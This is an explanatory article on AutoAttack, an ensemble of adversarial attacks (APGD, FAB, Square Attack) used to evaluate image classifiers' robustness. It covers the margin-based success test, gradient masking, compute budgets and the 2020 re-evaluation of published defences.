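# AutoAttack and its margin-based success criterion: what the score measures and when it misleads

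## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the margin

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and changing a picture's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice can often make them assign the wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four programs that search for adversarial examples. Researchers run it on a classifier to estimate how often small, deliberate changes cause errors, and report the result as a single percentage.

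The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks, by computing which changes to the input would push the output in the direction the attacker wanted. Researchers then proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later defeated a large number of them, and measuring how well a defence works has itself proved difficult.

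### The classifier and the allowed changes

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an image $x$ and returns $K$ raw scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit (the argmax). Software often converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which keeps the classes in the same order and so never changes the prediction.

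To the network, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of 3,072 small changes, and must stay within a budget called epsilon ($\epsilon$). Two ways of measuring the budget dominate:

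- Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$.
- Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed $\epsilon$.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, sets $\epsilon$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and at 0.5 under $\ell_2$. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 4/255. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by eight levels. The $\ell_2$ limit applies to the combined change across all the values, so an attacker could change one value by the full 0.5 or move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 levels.

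The altered image must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, and the same $\epsilon$ applied after that step would correspond to a different change in the raw image. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore keeps the rescaling inside the classifier and measures every budget on the raw image. The threat model consists of what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows.

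### Robust accuracy and why attacks only bound it from above

Let $y$ be the correct label of $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of allowed perturbations. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_{k} \, z_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \delta \in \Delta, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. "No change at all" is one of those perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered images.

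Nobody can try every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier errs on 100 of 1,000 test images without any attack, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 more. Anyone can verify those 400 by checking each altered image's distance from the original and running the classifier on it. The remaining 500 images may have no adversarial examples, or the attack may have missed them. The measured 50% is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. A paper overestimates robustness when it reports a higher figure than a better attack would leave in the same threat model.

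Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Accuracy measured under a weak attack can therefore be far above the true robust accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested published defences with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to below 10%.

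Lower bounds on robust accuracy also exist. For some networks, a mathematical proof called a certificate guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer on a given image. Croce and Hein report both bounds for one classifier of handwritten digits: a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between them. Bounds this close are unusual, because certified accuracy is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind. For most models, the upper bound is the only useful number available.

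### The margin

The margin condenses a classifier's $K$ logits into one number for each image. It is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among all the others:

$$m(x) = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j.$$

Plain argmax returns the correct class $y$ when the margin is positive, because $y$ outscores every other class, and returns a different class when the margin is negative, because at least one other class scores higher than $y$. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which the software has to break by some convention. An image is robust if its margin stays positive throughout the allowed set.

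Take a picture of a cat and a classifier with three classes.

| | Original image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for cat (correct) | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Logit for dog | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Logit for deer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Margin | 4.1 − 2.9 = 1.2 | 3.2 − 3.5 = −0.3 |
| Answer | cat | dog |

The perturbation lowered the cat logit by 0.9 and raised the dog logit by 0.6. Together, these changes reduced the margin by 1.5, more than its original value of 1.2, so the prediction flipped from cat to dog. The probability of cat fell from 75% to 41%, and the probability of dog rose from 23% to 56%.

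Uesato and colleagues have the attack minimise the margin directly. Croce and Hein write it with the opposite sign and call it the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Whether the classifier is correct depends only on the margin's sign. Multiplying all three logits in the example by 100 would raise the margin on the original image from 1.2 to 120 without changing the classifier's answer for any image, so a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness.

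The equivalence between a negative margin and an error holds for one decision rule, plain argmax. A decision rule is the whole procedure that turns a model's outputs into the system's final answer, and real systems may add steps of their own. For the margin to track real errors, five assumptions have to hold:

1. Each image has one correct label, and that label stays correct for every allowed perturbation. Researchers choose small values of $\epsilon$ for this reason. With large ones the assumption plainly fails: under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.
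2. The model has exactly one output per class, and the system's answer is the class with the highest output. If later code remaps or merges outputs, the margin describes an intermediate step.
3. The model is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same logits. A randomised model may answer differently from run to run, and Croce and colleagues point out that even the definition of robust accuracy then has to change.
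4. The system always answers. One that may refuse has a third possible outcome besides right and wrong, and the sign of the margin has no place for it.
5. All errors count alike. A malware filter's owner may care a great deal about a malicious program that passes as harmless and very little about the reverse. On ImageNet, as Athalye and colleagues remark, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

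### How an attack searches

The standard reference attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still gives it that role for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the image, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each colour value the direction and rate at which the loss changes. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attack runs as follows:

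1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set, by trimming any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range.
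5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

If the step is two levels and the budget is eight, a colour value that starts at 100 and always moves upward reaches 108 after four rounds, and the projection then keeps it there. An older, weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$.

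The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but the classifier's answer is constant except where it jumps from one class to another, so it gives no gradient to follow. The cross-entropy changes smoothly and serves as a surrogate, though a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If the first of three classes is correct and the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the answer is right and the loss is 0.92. With 45%, 55% and 0%, the answer is wrong, yet the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy alone may therefore select the first point over the second.

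### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training runs PGD on the training images and teaches the network to give the altered images their original labels. Formally, it looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The inner attack has to be strong. When the group trained networks on single-step FGSM examples with a large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD.

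In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy. At a budget of eight levels, their adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work, with nearly the same clean accuracy, and got 44.04%. The differences come almost entirely from the quality of the search. They are modest once the attack takes many steps, which fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD. They based this conjecture on restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly.

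Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The same network design reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. It also takes a lot of computation, because an attack runs inside the training loop. Even so, NIST names it as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, along with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, and formal verification. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, an adversarially trained model from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

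### Gradient masking and attackers who know the defence

PGD works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. A model has gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Rescaling the logits can be enough to cause this. In the three-logit example, multiplying the logits by 100 shrinks the probability left for the wrong classes to about $10^{-52}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't change the input. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

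Defensive distillation, an early defence, owed its apparent success to a similar effect. Carlini and Wagner reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but that their new attacks succeeded every time. They explained the mechanism in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Distillation enlarges the inputs to the softmax, and an attacker who shrinks them again and makes two other minor changes can succeed. Masking can also come from operations that have no proper gradient, from randomness, or from very deep chains of computation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training was among the defences that did not rely on masking,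 and their attacks did not overturn its claimed robustness.

An attacker who understands the defence can often undo the masking, so evaluators' assumptions about the attacker's knowledge matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set the rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that evaluators should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defence works, and the field has largely adopted it. The rule comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which a system may depend on a secret key but never on a secret method. A defence may keep small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

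This rule leads to the demand for adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without them "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned on earlier defences and a new defence may defeat them by accident. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues read the papers on thirteen defences for possible weak points and developed attacks to target them.

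Tailoring an attack to each defence takes time and skill, and two teams may do it differently. AutoAttack gives up this tailoring so that anyone can repeat the test. Three of its four attacks are white-box, meaning they use the model's gradients, and the fourth is black-box, meaning it uses only the model's outputs. The standard version runs all four with the same settings on every model.

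## The four attacks in AutoAttack and how an image is counted as broken

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, one maximising the cross-entropy and the other a loss that Croce and Hein designed for the attack. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is third and Square Attack is last. Auto-PGD was new in 2020, while FAB and Square Attack already existed. The four search in different ways, but each succeeds only if the classifier's top-scoring class on the altered image differs from the true one.

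### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses one step size from start to finish. Croce and Hein saw three weaknesses in this. The result depends heavily on the step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations however many remain, and the algorithm never checks whether it is still making progress. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, with a step size $\eta$ of $2\epsilon$.
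2. Compute the gradient of the loss and take an ordinary PGD step, including the projection, to a provisional point $u$.
3. Add three quarters of that step to one quarter of the previous move, and project again.
4. Record the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve $\eta$. After a halving, continue from the recorded best point.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, steps 2 and 3 are

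$$u^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta^t \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

The last term, called momentum, adds part of the previous move to the next one, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

Each colour value must stay within $\epsilon$ of its original, so the allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide. A first step of $2\epsilon$ therefore reaches or passes the edge from any point inside the range, and the projection then puts the value exactly on the edge. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and a colour value was 8 levels below its original one iteration ago and is 4 below now. If the gradient points upward, the provisional point is 8 levels above the original. The update adds three quarters of the move from −4 to +8, which is 9, and one quarter of the earlier move from −8 to −4, which is 1, so the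 new value is −4 + 9 + 1 = 6 levels above the original.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations $N$. If $d_j$ is the share of the iterations that lies between checkpoint $j-1$ and checkpoint $j$, then $d_1 = 0.22$ and

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06),$$

so checkpoint $j$ falls at iteration $(d_1 + \dots + d_j)\,N$, rounded up.

The first interval takes 22% of the iterations, and each later one is three percentage points shorter until the length reaches its minimum of 6%. AutoAttack uses 100 iterations, which gives intervals of 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, and checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

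- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval, at least 17 of the 22 steps have to succeed for the step size to survive.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first would miss. If the loss rises for four steps and returns to its starting value on the fifth, 80% of the steps count as successes even though the search has made no net progress.

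Eight checkpoints allow at most eight halvings of the step size, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/128$. For a budget of eight levels, the step size falls from 16 levels to a sixteenth of a level. The attack explores the whole allowed region early on and later refines the best point found. The schedule lengthens with the number of iterations, $N$. With more iterations, APGD raises the loss more slowly at first but reaches a higher value in the end.

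Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, giving each attack 100 iterations and five restarts. They ran PGD with three step sizes, with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of these six settings on 32 models when it maximised the cross-entropy, and on 37 when it maximised the CW loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where fixed steps of $2\epsilon$ did best. Croce and Hein regard PGD with such large steps as a form of informed random search. APGD's average gain was modest with the cross-entropy, leaving a robust accuracy of 54.00% compared with 54.84% for the best single PGD setting. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size, since switching APGD from the cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered the average to 49.46%.

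### Why the scale of the logits matters

The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the wrong classes. Because the probabilities add up to 1, Croce and Hein's formula for it can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, (\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

Each term has the probability of a wrong class as a factor, so the gradient vanishes when a model scales up its logits. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient alone does not weaken the attack. The attack stalls only when rounding turns the entries into exact zeros, which have no sign.

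Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images with $\epsilon = 0.031$, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in turn, and PGD was ineffective on the undivided logits. The search also stalled in their larger comparison on the same model, where all six versions of PGD, as well as APGD, gave the same robust accuracy of 78.94% with the cross-entropy loss, against a clean accuracy of 81.30%. When PGD maximised the CW loss instead, robust accuracy fell to about 40%.

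The CW loss avoids the softmax, but it still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on the logits only in ways that affect the classifier's decision.

### The DLR loss

Their answer, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{-m(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

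Here $m(x)$ is the margin, $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ is the third highest. If a classifier gives the logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 2 and the denominator is 4, so the loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100, and the loss is still −200/400 = −0.5. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the loss either, because the margin and the denominator are both differences between logits.

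The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the classifier is wrong. The denominator also affects which points the attack favors. Logits of 5, 3 and 3 have the same margin of 2 as logits of 5, 3 and 1, but their loss is −1 rather than −0.5. Because the attack maximizes the loss, it favors the point with 5, 3 and 1, where one wrong class has a higher logit than the other.

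DLR needs at least three classes because its formula uses the third-highest logit. When the true class has dropped to third place, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. This does not matter for a deterministic model, since the classifier is already wrong. With a randomised model, an attacker would want to continue until the model is wrong consistently across runs, and the cross-entropy loss still provides a gradient for doing so.

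The standard version of AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}.$$

The new denominator keeps the loss from getting stuck at −1 when the true class ranks first and the target class ranks third. In that case, the old denominator would equal the numerator. With the new denominator and logits of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the loss is −0.4 if the attack targets the second class and −0.8 if it targets the third. The targeted form needs at least four classes because the formula uses the fourth-highest logit.

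The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The target class only sets the direction of the search, and the attack still succeeds if the image ends up in a different wrong class.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five restarts of the untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, because nine runs of 100 iterations use almost twice as many iterations as five. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack usually did better.

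DLR can also do worse than other losses. On the model from Atzmon and colleagues, the untargeted form left robust accuracy at 44.50%, about four points higher than the CW loss did. Across all the models compared, however, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein chose DLR because its worst case was smaller. Other researchers have since proposed more losses for the same search.

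### FAB

PGD and APGD look for any error within a fixed budget. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes one. Croce and Hein published it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), where they state the goal as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{l \neq y} z_l(x+\delta) \geq z_y(x+\delta),$$

with $x + \delta$ a valid image. The condition says that the margin must be zero or negative.

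The boundary between two classes is the set of points at which their logits are equal. In a deep network this surface is curved, and finding the nearest point on it is hard. FAB replaces it with a flat approximation. Let $g = z_y - z_t$ be the gap between the true class and the target. Near the current point, $g$ changes roughly in line with its gradient, and setting this linear estimate to zero gives a flat boundary whose nearest point is easy to compute. Ignoring the limits on valid colour values, its $\ell_\infty$ distance from the current point is

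$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the entries of the gradient. If the gap is 1.2 and the sum is 60, the estimated distance is 0.02, or 5.1 of the 255 levels, which would fit within a budget of eight. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both numbers by 100 and leaves the distance unchanged.

In the implementation by Croce (2019), each iteration projects the current point and the original image onto the flat boundary and takes a weighted average of the results. The original image gets a weight of at most 10%, which keeps the search from drifting too far from it. Both moves overshoot by 5%, so the new point lands slightly beyond the estimated boundary. If the classifier then gives any wrong answer, the code moves the search 10% of the way back towards the original, after first recording the new point if it is closer to the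 original than earlier finds. After 100 iterations, the code accepts the smallest perturbation found only if it is no larger than $\epsilon$.

The budget $\epsilon$ hardly affects this search. When FAB starts from the original image, as it does in the standard version, it uses $\epsilon$ only at the end. A single run therefore gives an answer for every budget, although AutoAttack uses only one.

AutoAttack uses the targeted form because the untargeted one needs the gradients of all $K$ logits at each iteration, which is manageable with ten classes but takes too much computation with a thousand. The targeted form needs only the gradient of the gap between two classes' logits, and AutoAttack again runs it for nine targets.

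The FAB paper describes the attack as robust to gradient masking. This is true of masking by rescaling, as the distance formula shows, but the attack still needs useful gradients of the logits. Croce and Hein's later tests include a network by Xiao and colleagues (2020) whose output jumps as the input changes. Targeted FAB broke no images on this network, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

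### Square Attack

Square Attack uses no gradients. It proposes a random change, runs the classifier and keeps the change if it helps. The code in Torchattacks, a library that reimplements published attacks, shows each step.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the search starts by covering the image with vertical stripes in which every colour value is $\epsilon$ above or below the original. Each iteration then picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colour channels, randomly adds or subtracts $2\epsilon$ across the whole square. The code trims the result to the budget, so every value in the square ends up at one edge of its range. It keeps the change only if the margin falls. The search on an image ends once the margin is zero or negative. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack instead removes the perturbation from one square window and moves that part of the budget to another.

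The squares shrink as the search goes on. The first ones cover 80% of the image's area, and the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, where a query is one run of the classifier. On a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the sides shrink from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3.

This schedule was written for 10,000 queries. AutoAttack stops after 5,000 without compressing the schedule to fit, so it never reaches the last two sizes, squares of 2 by 2 pixels and single pixels. Torchattacks compresses the schedule by default, so the same attack with the same number of queries shrinks its squares at different points in the two libraries.

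Square Attack only compares one margin with another, so rescaling the logits does not affect its choices, and neither do zero or misleading gradients. But it needs many more runs of the classifier, and Croce and Hein found it weaker than the gradient attacks on most CIFAR-10 models. On MNIST it was usually the strongest of the four.

### The role of the margin in each attack

Each attack has an objective, which is the quantity it tries to raise or lower, and a test for whether an image is broken. The margin can serve as either.

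| Attack | Objective | Is the margin the objective? | Is the margin's sign the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raise the cross-entropy | No | Yes |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Close the gap to one target class, relative to the spread of the logits | Only in rescaled form, when the target is the strongest rival | Yes |
| Targeted FAB | Find the smallest perturbation that causes an error | No, it enters as a constraint | Yes, together with the distance limit |
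| Square Attack | Lower the margin | Yes | Yes |

Only Square Attack stops working on an image as soon as the margin reaches zero. APGD and FAB complete all 100 iterations of a run and record along the way whether the classifier has misclassified the image. If a run succeeds, the code skips the remaining target classes for that image.

APGD records the point with the highest loss, which guides the search, and separately records the latest point that the classifier got wrong. It returns the misclassified point if there is one. A poor objective may still misdirect the search, but it cannot make APGD discard an error it has already found.

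### From four attacks to one percentage

The official code keeps a list with one entry per test image, which marks the image as still robust or as broken. It fills in and updates the list as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered images. Mark every image that it gets wrong as broken, and never attack those images.
2. Take all images still marked as robust and run the first attack on them.
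3. Run the classifier once more on each image that the attack returns, and compare the top-scoring class with the true label. If they differ, mark the image as broken and save the altered version.
4. Pass the remaining images, in their original form, to the next attack, and repeat until all four attacks have run or no image is left.
5. Divide the number of images still marked as robust by the number of all test images.

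Once any attack succeeds on an image in any run, AutoAttack permanently counts that image as broken. This is correct for a deterministic classifier, because one adversarial example proves that the image is not robust.

The final figure therefore reflects the worst case for each image, and it can be lower than the figure for any single attack. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, each attack was run on its own. The two versions of APGD left 44.75% and 44.28% of the test images correctly classified, FAB left 44.75%, and Square Attack left 53.10%. Together the four attacks left 44.04%, so the ensemble broke 24 more of the 10,000 test images than the best single attack.

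Every attack starts from the original images, so the order of the attacks barely affects the final score for a deterministic model. Running the fastest attack first saves compute, because it removes the easy images and leaves fewer for the slower attacks to process.

Step 3 checks only the label, so each attack must keep its own perturbations within the budget. At the end, the program prints the largest perturbation used so that the user can inspect it. Step 3 also handles ties slightly differently from Square Attack, which stops when the margin reaches zero, meaning a tie. Step 3 counts a tied image as broken only if the software resolves the tie in favour of a wrong class.

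### The standard, plus and rand versions

The code offers three ready-made versions. Under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets they contain the following runs, with 100 iterations in each run of APGD or FAB:

| | Standard | Plus | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run | 5 runs | 1 run, 20 gradients per iteration |
| Untargeted APGD with DLR | none | 5 runs | 1 run, 20 gradients per iteration |
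| Targeted APGD with DLR | 9 targets | 9 targets | none |
| Untargeted FAB | none | 5 runs | none |
| Targeted FAB | 9 targets | 9 targets | none |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | none |

According to the project's notes, the standard version has used the targeted attacks since August 2020, so earlier results may come from a different set of attacks. Users can also choose which attacks to run.

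The rand version is for models whose output changes from run to run. On such a model, a single gradient may point the wrong way by chance. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues had used against randomised defences, averages several gradients at the same point before each step. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +1 in 12 of 20 runs and −1 in the other 8. A single gradient would have the wrong sign 40% of the time, but the average of +0.2 has the right sign. On a deterministic model, all 20 gradients are the same, so averaging them only makes the attack slower.

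The rand version leaves out both forms of FAB, the targeted form of APGD, and Square Attack. FAB is a poor fit for randomised models because it returns points very close to the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model can restore the correct answer. There is less reason to leave out Square Attack, since Croce and Hein ran a modified form of it on some randomised defences in their paper, accepting a change if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. Without it, the rand version in the code has no black-box attack to use if the gradients are still misleading after averaging.

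The code and the paper also differ in how they score randomised models. Croce and Hein ran the model five times on the altered images, chose for each test image the attack that fooled the model most often, and reported the average accuracy. The code runs the model once on each altered image and keeps that result. Even APGD, which averages the gradient over 20 runs, records errors from only the last run. A chance error can therefore count as a success, and a strong adversarial example can be missed because the model happens to classify it correctly when checked. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *AutoAttackFix* (2025), replaced the single check with 20 runs and selected the altered image with the lowest accuracy. They report that this raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points on models that clean their input with a randomised image generator.

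### The budget

For an image that survives every attack, the standard version runs 100 iterations of APGD with the cross-entropy, 900 of targeted APGD, 900 of targeted FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack. That makes 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries, or 6,900 steps if each iteration and each query counts as one. The plus version runs 3,300 gradient iterations and the same 5,000 queries. The rand version runs only 200 iterations but computes 4,000 gradients.

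With AutoAttack's standard settings, an image that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries. That makes 6,900 steps, not the 4,900 often quoted. Adding iterations to queries is questionable anyway, because they take different amounts of computation. A query needs one forward pass, an APGD iteration needs a forward and a backward pass, and a FAB iteration needs three passes because it runs the classifier again to check the new point. By this count, a surviving image takes about 9,700 passes: 2,000 for APGD, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for the queries.

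Most test sets cost less per image, because broken images drop out along the way. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More* (2025), measured the average on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For one adversarially trained network under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, these were the running totals:

| After | Passes per image | Share of images broken |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 196 | 28.6% |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | 1,440 | 32.2% |
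| Targeted FAB | 3,290 | 32.2% |
| Square Attack | 6,683 | 32.2% |

FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the computation and broke no further images. Results were nearly the same for the other two adversarially trained networks in the study, and Melis and colleagues doubt that the full ensemble is worth the extra computation for such models. On their fourth network, which relied on obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which kind of model they are testing therefore has a good reason to run the full ensemble.

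### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because the user has nothing to tune. It does have parameters, but they fixed the values in advance for every model: the momentum of 0.75, the 75% threshold, the checkpoints, FAB's overshoot and backward step, the schedule of squares, the nine targets and the number of iterations. Two teams that test the same model with the same version should get nearly the same figure, and neither can make a defence look better by choosing a weak step size. The code has changed little in recent years. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the official repository, *fra31/auto-attack*, dates its last update to May 2024.

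AutoAttack's fixed settings are not the best for every model. On the network with abrupt jumps, Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run. Robust accuracy under that attack fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, though they measured the second figure on only 500 images. Robust accuracy under the full standard ensemble was 18.50%, so its fixed budget overstated this model's robustness by about ten points.

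The user still chooses the norm, $\epsilon$, the test images, the version and the function to attack, all of which affect the result. The function must take an image and return one logit per class, and the code applies the argmax to its output. If the deployed system then remaps or rejects some of those answers, AutoAttack doesn't test that step unless the user builds it into the function.

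## The 2020 test of published defences and how AutoAttack became the default

Croce and Hein tested their fixed settings on defences that other researchers had published. They gathered 49 deterministic classifiers and six randomised ones from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained a few with the released code. Some authors did not reply or could not supply a model, so the collection is incomplete. Of the 49 deterministic classifiers, 43 had been published with claims of $\ell_\infty$ robustness and six with claims of $\ell_2$ robustness. Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks with the same settings on all 49, using the full test set or, for ImageNet, 1,000 images.

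For 48 of the 49 models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The median difference was about four points, so most of the original evaluations overstated robustness but were still informative. Very small differences mean little, because some papers had tested on only part of the test set. The largest drop, from a reported 64.25% to zero, was for an MNIST classifier by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019).

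The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues (2019). They had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. An image that survives therefore gets up to 36,000 gradient iterations, about 19 times AutoAttack's 1,900.

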